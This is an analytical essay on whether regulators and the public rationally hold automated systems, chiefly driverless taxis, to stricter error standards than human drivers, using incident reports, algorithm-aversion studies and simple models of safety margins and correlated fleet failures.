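# Whether it is rational to hold machines to stricter error standards than humans

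## What a stricter error standard means and what would make it rational

Automated systems now do work that only people used to do, such as driving taxis, and regulators, courts and the public often tolerate fewer mistakes from them than from people. Some lawyers, philosophers and engineers defend this difference. Others call it a harmful bias, because using a machine that errs less often than a person would reduce mistakes. The dispute is partly about facts (how machines fail, and how well anyone can measure those failures) and partly about what a limit on errors is for. Most of the measured evidence comes from driverless cars.

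An incident in Austin, Texas, shows the two treatments side by side. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stood on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out while children boarded. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and to stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account based on video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The first vehicle to stop was an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Three passenger cars then passed the bus. The taxi's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The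 taxi then drove past the bus, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles wrongly passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

A human driver whom the bus's cameras catch doing this gets a $300 fine, which arrives much like a road toll, according to Fox 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. Waymo gets citations too, but they are the least of the consequences it has faced. Before the Oltorf Street incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an inquiry into similar incidents, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB then began its own investigation,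 to which the school district and Waymo are parties but the other five drivers are not. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 of the cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The taxi passed the bus because a person gave it a wrong answer, which complicates the case. "Machine" has to mean the whole system that does the job, including remote staff, because that system replaces the human driver.

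### Baseline, parity and margin

An *error standard* is the rate, severity or kind of error above which a decision-maker, human or machine, may not operate. The *human baseline* is the error rate of the people whom the machine would replace, on the same task in the same conditions. Error counts alone don't show whether a machine beats that baseline. Over the school year to mid-January, Waymo's cars received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations that Austin's school police issued for passing buses, or about a third of one percent, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo's cars did better than people only if they made up more than that share of the traffic that met stopped school buses, and the citation counts don't show whether they did. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that he was confident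 his cars were "superior to human drivers" around school buses, and he cited thousands of encounters a week nationwide, but a violation rate can't be calculated from a national count of encounters and a local count of violations.

The strictness of a standard also depends on which humans form the baseline. The industry uses the term *positive risk balance* for a driverless car that is safer than a human driver, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against measuring it with a generic national death rate. The comparison should match the roads the car will drive on and include injuries as well as deaths. One could also exclude drunk or otherwise impaired drivers, which would make the baseline harder to beat. The choice of baseline can change the limit considerably. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives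 estimated rates for the first quarter of 2026 of 0.47 road deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. A limit set at Mississippi's rate would permit more than three times as many deaths per mile as one set at Minnesota's.

*Parity* is the rule that a machine is acceptable if its expected harm is no greater than the human baseline. A *margin* is how far below the baseline the machine's error rate has to be. With a baseline of *b* errors a year and a margin of *m*, the limit is *b* × (1 − *m*), so parity is a margin of zero. Some writers treat parity as a floor. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), for instance, proposes that AI systems which affect people must meet at least the standard that applies to a human in the same situation, such as a nurse diagnosing sepsis or a judge passing sentence. This leaves open whether there should be a margin and how large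 it should be. Safety engineers also have rules for deciding when a remaining risk is low enough, and these need not involve a comparison with humans.

An imaginary city can illustrate the numbers. Its 100,000 people drive 1 billion miles a year and have 200 serious-injury crashes and 12 deaths. The death rate is roughly that of the United States, which NHTSA puts at 1.19 per 100 million miles for 2024, or about 12 per billion, and projects at 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, so 12 is now a little high, though the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. Waymo's own safety data provide a rough check on the figure for serious crashes. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over about 271 million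 driverless miles to June 2026, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies a human benchmark of about 58 crashes, or a little over 210 per billion miles.

How large a margin might a regulator want? Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, notes in Oxford Law Blogs' *Machine Performance and Human Failure* that scholars and practitioners have considered 10, 90 and even 99.9 percent. If machines did all the driving in the example city, the limits would be these:

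| Rule | Serious crashes a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 200 | 12 |
| 10% margin | 180 | 10.8 |
| 90% margin | 20 | 1.2 |
| 99.9% margin | 0.2 | 0.012 |

A 99.9 percent margin means one serious crash every five years in a city that drives a billion miles a year. A 10 percent margin is smaller than the ordinary drift in human drivers' safety. The American death rate per mile fell by a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so a regulator who requires machines to be "10 percent safer than human drivers" is asking for very little without specifying which year's drivers.

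### Five things that "stricter" can mean

By Waymo's own figures, its cars would have about 10 serious crashes a year in the example city, half of what even a 90 percent margin allows. Federal agencies are investigating the cars anyway. This is consistent, because a limit on serious crashes is only one of at least five ways a city can be stricter with machines than with people.

1. It can require a lower *true rate*, meaning the error rate that the system really has: 180 serious crashes a year, or 20, instead of 200.
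2. It can require more proof of the rate. The limit stays at 200, but the company has to supply more miles or better data to show that its *measured rate*, which comes from a limited sample, is close to the true one.
3. It can lower the worst case that it will tolerate. It might accept an average of 20 crashes a year and still turn away a system with a one-in-fifty chance each year of causing 500 in a single day, although over the long run that chance adds only ten crashes a year.
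4. It can ban certain kinds of error whatever the total. Driving past a stopped school bus could be on the list, and no number of crashes avoided elsewhere would make up for it.
5. It can respond more heavily to each error, with a recall or a suspension where a human driver would pay a fine.

An argument for one of these may not support the others. Suppose the city's only worry is that the taxis have covered just five million miles. Human drivers would have about one serious crash in that distance, so a record with no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety. This is a good reason to ask for more proof. If the rate over another few hundred million miles is 190 a year, the worry is gone, and anyone who still wants 20 needs a different argument.

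The Austin school police had their own reason for treating the taxis differently. Travis Pickford, their assistant chief, conceded to Fox 7 Austin that 24 violations seemed like very few, but said that about 98 percent of the people who got a citation in the first semester did not get a second. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). This does not prove that the fines worked on people, since many of those drivers may seldom meet a school bus. If the fines did work, Pickford has a reason for a heavier response to the company, one that gets the software changed. But he has no reason yet to think that the taxis pass buses more often than people do, and so no reason to hold them to a lower error rate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again before it had turned off its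 lights or pulled in its stop arm, and that every affected car had received new software. If the update had worked, Pickford would no longer have had a reason for a heavier response. But the violations continued, and NHTSA is now asking for evidence that the remedy is adequate.

The same confusion occurs outside driving. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for rules against AI systems that state falsehoods, gives several reasons why high standards of truthfulness could be less burdensome for AI than for people. AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards consistently, which supports requiring a lower error rate. Monitoring them could be cheaper, which supports asking for more proof. Harsh penalties may be more acceptable when no human right to speak is at stake, which supports a heavier response to errors. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the other two.

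### When a difference in treatment is rational

Treating machines and humans differently is rational if and only if they differ in a way that matters to the aims of the standard, and the difference in treatment is proportionate to that difference.

Eidenmüller gives an example of a difference that does not bear on the aims. Humans enjoy driving and machines do not, and he points out that people might enjoy it less if driverless cars filled the roads. That may be a real loss, but a driverless car that never crashed would contribute to it just as much as one that crashed occasionally. The loss is at most a reason to limit the number of driverless cars, and it does not support any particular error rate.

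The margin should match the harm that the crash statistics leave out. Suppose driverless taxis in the example city sometimes block ambulances, and the city estimates that the extra delay, beyond what human drivers cause, is as bad as 20 serious crashes a year. The crash statistics don't include this harm, so the taxis do no more harm than human drivers only if they cause 180 crashes or fewer. That gives the city a sound case for a 10 percent margin, which could equally be called parity with all the harm counted. The city has no case for a 90 percent margin unless someone can identify uncounted harm equal to 180 crashes a year.

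Eidenmüller's own defence of stricter standards is also weak on how much stricter they should be. On a welfare-economic view, he argues, a machine that is marginally safer than a human is safe enough. But if humans and machines are categorically different, he thinks it "completely rational and consistent" to require more of machines. We cannot avoid living among other people, whereas we decide whether to let machines in. That may well be a relevant difference, but it is as compatible with requiring machines to be 10 percent safer as with requiring them to be 99.9 percent safer. Eidenmüller is more convincing when he says that the answer depends on a society's deeper commitments. A city that wants only to have as few people hurt as possible will find fewer relevant differences than a city that also wants some person to answer for each death. The test does not choose between those aims, so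 whoever sets the standard has to state them and hold human drivers to them as well.

Whether a stricter standard is rational is a separate question from whether people commonly favor one, which surveys can answer, and from whether it suits the industry. One company may aim for far fewer crashes than human drivers have because one bad crash could put it out of business. A competitor may lobby for parity with human drivers because a stricter standard would delay its launch. Both may be acting sensibly, but the city still does not know whether its limit should be 200 or 20.

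Defenders of a stricter standard appeal to several differences between machines and humans. Every car in a fleet can have the same fault. A new system has a short record. Machines may fail in conditions unlike those of their training, and an adversary may look for ways to make them fail. There may be no person who can fairly be held responsible for the harm, and the people who get hurt may not be the ones who would have been hurt before. A critic will say that none of these differences explains why people hold machines to a stricter standard, and that people simply mind a mistake more when a machine makes it.

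## The argument that the stricter standard is only a bias

Some American road safety officials share this critic's view. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, responded by complaining of a double standard. He said in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wanted the standard to be "progress, not perfection", with officials judging the cars on data from millions of miles instead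 of overreacting to a single viral video.

The slogan rules out less than it seems to. A limit of zero crashes would demand perfection, but a limit 68 percent below the human baseline would not, and on these figures Waymo already meets it. Anyone who thinks that a city should ask for no margin at all needs a further argument. The usual one goes like this:

1. What matters about an error is the harm it does.
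2. If a machine and a human err equally often and equally badly, they do equal harm.
3. So their errors deserve equal tolerance.

If this *consistency argument* is sound, a fleet that causes 200 serious crashes a year in the example city is exactly as acceptable as the human drivers who cause 200 now. A city that asks the fleet for 180 has to deny one of the premises, or show that the fleet's true rate is above 200. Each justification for a stricter standard does one or the other:

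| Justification | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Every car in a fleet can have the same fault | That equal rates mean equal harm, since a year's crashes could all come on one day |
| The record is short, conditions may change, or an adversary may interfere | Neither premise, only the claim that the machine's true rate equals the human one |
| No person can fairly answer for the harm | That only harm matters |
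| The machine harms different people | That only the amount of harm matters |
| Engineers could cut the machine's errors cheaply | That only harm matters, since the cost of avoiding it matters too |

The argument also leaves open how much error to tolerate. A city could treat humans and machines alike by taking licences away from its worst drivers until people cause only 100 serious crashes a year, and then holding the fleet to the same limit.

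People who accept the argument usually give a psychological explanation for why so many others reject its conclusion. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) criticizes AI policy in general, arguing that policymakers compare AI with an ideal world in which nobody errs when they should compare it with people as they are. He attributes much of this to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer a worse decision by a human to a better one by an algorithm.

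### What the experiments measured

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments where people could win money by betting on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In three, the task was to predict from application files how well business students had done. In the other two, it was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, while others watched a human (usually themselves), both or neither. All then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

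The model was more accurate than the human forecasters every time. They made 15 to 29 percent more error on the students and almost twice as much error on the states. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the model err lowered their confidence in it, but seeing the human err significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four.

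The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated, so participants who expected it to be nearly perfect had good reason to think less of it when its forecasts missed a student's true percentile by about 23 points on average. Choosing the human instead is harder to defend. Of the 741 people who watched both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four experiments the difference could have been chance. Participants who were equally confident in both forecasters mostly chose the human.

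These people risked a few dollars at most. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered surveys of 4,566 Americans about being driven. In the first survey, only 11 percent said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. Respondents who rated their own driving highly wanted the car to be safer than other respondents did. Another group answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company, and at the higher levels of safety, more people would accept the human than an equally safe driverless car.

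In the third survey, people on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. Shariff and colleagues also tested whether correcting people's view of themselves would lower these demands. They told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, giving driving as one example. This half rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, against the 73rd for everyone else, and they demanded less safety from human drivers. But there was no detectable drop in the safety they demanded from driverless cars.

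So the correction widened the gap between the two demands. This result also counts against one of the explanations Shariff and colleagues had proposed. If people asked so much of the cars because they overrated their own driving, a humbler view of it should have made them ask less. That leaves algorithm aversion, which is more a name for the gap than an explanation of it. Psychologists have suggested other causes, including dread, heavy press coverage of the first deaths involving driverless cars, and betrayal aversion, which is people's special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect them.

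*Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a Scientific American article by César Hidalgo, describes how his team showed thousands of Americans scenarios in which either a person or a machine did something, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator. The team then modelled how wrong people thought the action was, given how harmful and how intentional it seemed to them. Judgments of machines depended almost entirely on harm, while judgments of people depended on harm multiplied by intention. An accident involves harm without intention, so people judge the machine more harshly. Hidalgo did not find the uniform penalty that a simple preference for humans would have added to every machine scenario.

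In Hidalgo's scenarios, people judge machines by harm alone, as the consistency argument says they should, but excuse other people who meant no harm. This weakens the argument as a defence of machines, because any inconsistency could just as well lie in leniency towards humans. The scenarios also measure blame for something that has already happened, which is a poor guide to what error rate is acceptable. A driver who means no harm deserves less blame than one who does, but whether he should keep his licence may still depend on how often he crashes.

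### Whether the pattern holds in newer studies

Shariff and colleagues ran their third survey when fear of driverless cars was rising. They recruited participants on May 22, 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American Automobile Association polls had just shown that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car had increased from 63 to 73 percent in six months.

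Newer research suggests that the general aversion to AI is small. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found "a small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and puts the average effect at −0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had dealt with a human would react more favorably than one who had dealt with an AI about 56 percent of the time. The second meta-analysis attributes much of the resistance to how researchers study it, but also finds more resistance in transport and public safety, where error standards matter most.

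A third meta-analysis, by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan (2025), it found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. A taxi ride needs little tailoring, so if this result applies to driving, aversion to driverless taxis should depend mostly on whether people believe the taxis drive better than humans, a factual belief that evidence could change.

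The 2026 studies still find the aversion. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour, 2026) reports that customers tend to react more negatively to automated service than to people. In the laboratory experiment in *When it really matters* (2026), participants became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though it was recognizably better than a human expert. On the bias view, this is the worst time to avoid the algorithm, because using it would do the most good then.

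Familiarity seems to matter too. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college whose admissions officer, or admissions algorithm, had failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. Participants rated the mistake from 1 to 6 (most serious). When they read that human officers normally did the job, they rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When they read that algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, but mostly because people became harsher on the human. If driverless cars become normal, people might mind human crashes more without minding the machines' crashes much less.

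The kind of mistake also matters. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people rely less on an algorithm after it makes a "blatant" mistake, one that even a person with little expertise can confidently recognize. For example, anyone can see that a car should not have passed a stopped school bus, even though most people can't judge whether a fleet's crash rate is good. Relying less on the system after such a mistake is not obviously foolish, because an odd mistake can reveal a gap in what the system can handle, but the mistake is still poor evidence about the overall error rate.

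The pattern does not appear in every setting. Computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reported mistakes by human and AI tutors equally often, five times each. One student excused an AI tutor's error by saying that AI "doesn't remember a lot", and another excused a human tutor's by saying that "we humans make mistakes". The sample was tiny, and a tutor's mistake does little damage.

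These results measure attitudes and choices, not the level of safety people demand, so they don't show whether the gap between 79 and 68 has closed. There is some reason to doubt that reminding people of the human record, as Adkins does, would close it. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analyzed a 2024 national survey. People who worried about dangerous drivers in their community rated AI's driving slightly better, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which made them rate its driving worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

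### From a biased demand to a mistaken standard

Even if algorithm aversion explains the whole gap, the stricter standard could still be right. The council of the example city might set the fleet's limit at 180 serious crashes because a video of a driverless taxi frightened its members. If the taxis delay ambulances as much as in the earlier example, those delays make 180 the right limit, even though the council chose it for a bad reason.

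The origin of a judgment does matter when nothing else supports the judgment. If the council's whole case is that residents find 200 crashes by machines unacceptable, and residents would feel the same however safe the machines were, their feeling is not evidence about safety. At most, the psychology can rule out public discomfort as a reason for a margin, without affecting other reasons. Zhang accepts something like this limit, since he says he is criticizing the thinking behind AI proposals, not the conclusion of any particular one.

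Not every cause of algorithm aversion is a bias. Zhang lists five causes from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe, including ignorance of why algorithms perform well, a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's, and a desire for agency. A person who accepts a few more mistakes in order to make her own decisions is not confused. She may be entitled to make that choice for herself, but it is less clear that she may impose it on passengers who would prefer a safer self-driving car.

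Shariff and colleagues asked people what they would ride in, which is a different question from what a city should license. Suppose a tenth of the example city's drivers are reckless. They drive 100 million of the city's billion miles a year and have 100 of its 200 serious crashes, a rate of 1,000 per billion miles. Everyone else has 100 crashes in 900 million miles, or about 111 per billion. A driverless taxi with a rate of 150 would be 25 percent better than the city's average of 200, but nine residents in ten would be right to refuse it on safety grounds, because they drive more safely themselves. If the reckless tenth switched to the taxi completely, they would have 15 crashes a year instead of 100, and the city's total would fall from 200 to 115. The city should therefore license the taxi, even though most of its residents have good reason not to ride in it.

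These invented figures also show that a percentile is a poor guide to the size of a safety margin. The taxi is a quarter safer than the average but safer than only a tenth of drivers, because a few terrible drivers raise the average crash rate. In a city like this, someone who demands a car safer than 79 percent of drivers is asking for much more than parity, and we can't say how much more without knowing how crashes are spread among drivers. People's high opinion of their own driving is also partly excusable, because most drivers can be better than the average driver, although only half can be better than the median one. The typical respondent in the first survey thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. In the example city, serious crashes would fall by 44 percent if everyone drove like the careful majority. The later surveys used percentiles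 to avoid this problem with averages, and most people still placed themselves in the top half.

A survey answer may also reflect doubt about the safety figure. Suppose a company tells you that its fleet would cause 100 serious crashes a year in the example city, and you think there is a one-in-four chance that the true number is 500. You should expect 200 crashes (three quarters of 100 plus a quarter of 500), the same number that human drivers cause. If you refuse any fleet with a claimed rate above 100, you may seem to demand a 50 percent margin when you only want the fleet to match human drivers and don't trust the company. Shariff and colleagues asked people to imagine a given level of safety but did not ask whether they would believe such a figure. Such doubt is a reason to ask for more proof rather than to set a lower limit.

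Doubt can't explain everything, however. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues could see the true outcomes, and many still bet on the forecaster that had done worse. So bias, along with reasonable caution, probably contributes to the demand for safer machines, but the surveys don't show how much each contributes.

### The parallel dispute over transparency

Philosophers have similarly debated whether algorithms should have to be more transparent than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge or a doctor can give reasons, but these often come after the decision and don't match the process that led to it.

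In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates this as an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill rejects the second because he thinks the hidden processes in human minds are stable, safe and much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems are diverse and change quickly. He argues that an AI's hidden processes could lead to decisions no person would make, from new and better-hidden forms of racism to the destruction of humanity. An AI could therefore be more dangerous than a judge even if its explanations were just as plausible.

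The point that people overrate human decision-makers also applies to error rates, where it is easier to prove because crashes can be counted, unlike the transparency of a mind. The Psychologist describes research on people's illusion that they understand how other humans decide, and notes that a solid track record would ease concern about either kind of decision-maker. In the debate over error rates, however, the track record is itself in dispute.

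Hill's objection applies in a weaker form. If a fleet really causes 200 serious crashes a year, the strangeness of the process behind them doesn't make the crashes worse. It is a reason to doubt that next year's number will also be 200, or to worry about a disaster that no human driver would cause. It therefore supports requiring more evidence or a less severe worst case, but it doesn't show that a known rate of 200 is too high.

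Another defence of the transparency double standard is that when a machine malfunctions because of some technical detail, we need an explanation of its design to understand what went wrong. For example, a court can fine a driver for passing a school bus without knowing anything about his brain, but Waymo could not fix its Austin taxis without finding the fault in their software. In a later paper, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often enough to assess an automated decision, and he sets out when a deeper explanation is needed. Even if the defence succeeds, it concerns what a company must do after an error, not how many errors it may make.

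Hill's claim that human minds are alike also needs qualifying when the machine is a car. He counts uniformity in people's favor because it makes them predictable. But two self-driving taxis running the same software are more alike than any two drivers. This is reassuring as long as the software is good, but if it has a fault, every taxi in the fleet has it.

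## Errors that repeat across a whole fleet

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car without stopping it. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The same mistake by a human driver would have been evidence about only that driver, but Waymo had to recall 3,791 vehicles and reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that 100 percent of them had the defect.

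A fault that every copy shares can produce a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes many units fail together. Copies of a driving system share training data as well as code, so a situation missing from that data is unfamiliar to every car. The cars also rely on the same servers for routes and the same remote staff for advice.

Human errors coincide too. Ice and fog cause crashes all over a city on the same morning, and drivers copy one another, as the vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin may have done. So the fair comparison is between a fleet's tendency to fail together and the same tendency in human drivers, which is above zero. But a software release can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, and human drivers have no equivalent.

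A shared fault doesn't always cause errors at the same time. Each taxi with the school-bus fault erred only when it met a school bus, and the taxis met buses at different times. For a hundred cars to fail in the same hour, something has to trigger the fault in all of them, such as a storm or a lost connection.

### How correlation changes the numbers

Suppose the example city has 1,000 driverless taxis, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling in the road on any given day. The city should expect an average of one stalled taxi a day, whether or not the taxis tend to stall together. Correlation changes how much the daily number varies around that average.

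Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that each one fails, and r the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each car adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each ordered pair of cars adds r × p(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so:

variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 1,000, p = 0.001 and independent failures, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1. With a correlation of r = 0.1, it rises to about 10 because the formula multiplies r by N − 1, which is 999 here. The average is still 1.

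Two fleets of 1,000 cars can have the same average number of stalls per day and the same correlation between cars, but very different worst days. In one fleet, no cars stall on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth a fault stalls about 100. In the other, cars stall singly, a little less than once a day, but on one day in 10,000 (about every 27 years) all 1,000 stall at once. Both fleets average one stalled car a day, with a correlation of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 10. A city that could cope with 100 stalled cars but not with 1,000 would want to know which fleet it was getting, and it can't learn that from the average and the correlation.

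Correlation also weakens backups. Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. Imagine a car with two braking channels, either of which can stop it. Each channel fails with probability p, and a fraction β of its failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is:

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

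If two channels each fail with probability p = 0.001 and their failures are independent (β = 0), they fail together one time in a million. If 10 percent of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), they fail together about one time in 9,900, or roughly 100 times as often. Reducing shared causes can help almost as much as making each channel more reliable. With β still at 10 percent, making each channel ten times as reliable makes joint failure only ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent. Cutting β to 1 percent, without improving either channel, makes joint failure about nine times rarer.

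### The outages in Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, got stuck in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Tech Brew put the company's fleet in the city at over 1,000, so about a tenth of it may have failed together. Local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped in the fast lanes of expressways. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind, but there were no reports of injuries.

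Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers and that the driving software was a less likely cause. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' own safety check, which stopped them. Both could be right, since a lost connection might trigger such a check. By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause.

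The Chinese government suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles across the industry and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, which had not caused the outage. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that officials finished the review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits. Including the competitors makes sense if their cars depend on servers in the same way as Baidu's, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because the cause of the outage hasn't been published.

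On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them stood still. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

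A small excess of requests is enough to create a long queue. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, cars hardly wait when nine arrive, but when twelve arrive the queue grows by two a minute and reaches 120 cars after an hour. The remote assistant is in effect a backup for the software, so the beta-factor model applies. The power cut caused the cars to need help and also delayed that help by overwhelming the staff. Tech Brew reports that the cellular network was also down.

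### Whether correlation justifies a lower limit

These cases show that fleets can fail together, but not that a fleet should have to err less often than people. If 200 serious crashes a year do the same harm whether they happen on one day or on 200 different days, a fleet that causes them all at once is no worse on average than human drivers who spread them out. The argument for a stricter standard needs a further premise, either that harm grows faster than the number of failures, that the same people suffer repeatedly, or that a society may reasonably mind one large loss more than many small ones that add up to the same total.

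Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. Traffic can drive around one stalled taxi, but 100 can block the streets that tow trucks and ambulances need. Suppose that n taxis stalled on the same day do n + 0.01n² units of harm, so that 100 together do 200 units, about twice what they would do on separate days. The expected daily harm is then the mean number of stalls plus 0.01 × (variance + mean²). For the example fleet, this is 1.02 units if failures are independent and 2.02 if r = 0.1. If the correlation stays the same, the company has to halve its failure rate to bring the harm back to about 1.02.

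This is a sound argument for a margin of about 50 percent, but the figure depends on the assumed harm, and for crashes the margin may be much smaller. The fleet from the start of the discussion causes 20 serious crashes in an ordinary year and has a one-in-fifty chance each year of causing 500 in a single day. Suppose the city's hospitals can properly treat the victims of 20 crashes in a day, and each crash beyond that does twice the harm. The disaster then counts as 980 crashes instead of 500, and adds 19.6 a year to the expected total instead of 10. The extra 9.6 is about 5 percent of the human baseline of 200. Even after this adjustment, the fleet does about a fifth of the harm that human drivers do.

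Aversion to large losses is harder to defend. It makes sense for people to pay more than the expected loss for insurance because the last dollars they lose hurt more than the first. That reason doesn't justify a city paying extra to avoid a disaster, because the hundredth death is as great a loss as the first. Suppose the city can afford either to remove a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people or to prevent two ordinary road deaths every year. If it chooses to prevent the disaster, on average one more person dies each year. A disaster also ruins families and neighbourhoods and may shut down a transport system, so harm can grow faster than the number of failures. But once the city has counted those harms, it has little reason to add a separate aversion to large losses.

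### When many institutions rely on one model

In decisions about people, correlated errors can repeatedly affect the same person. Suppose ten employers use software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten. If the errors are independent, applicants get one wrong rejection on average, and practically nobody gets ten. If all ten employers run the same software on the same applications, there are still 10,000 wrong rejections, but they all fall on 1,000 people, who are rejected by every employer.

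In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not usually wrong the applicant, who can try elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when one algorithm, or several that rely on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. They propose adding randomness to the decisions so that the same people don't lose every time.

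Human prejudice can also cause repeated errors against the same people. If most recruiters in a city look down on one neighbourhood, its residents will be rejected repeatedly, just as they would be by shared software. So correlated errors count against the software only when it fails the same people more consistently than human recruiters do.

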